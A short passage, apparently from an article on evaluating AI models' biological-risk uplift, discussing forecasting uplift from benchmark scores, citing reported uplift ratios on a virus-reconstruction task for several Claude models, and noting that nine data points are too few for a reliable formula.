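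Forecasts might eventually help too. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. On one virus-reconstruction task in their review, the uplift ratio rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the public studies they list contain only nine such ratios, from several tasks, which is too few to support a reliable formula. A forecast of uplift also wouldn't show whether a model could soon work alone, so a developer would need to forecast its solo success separately.
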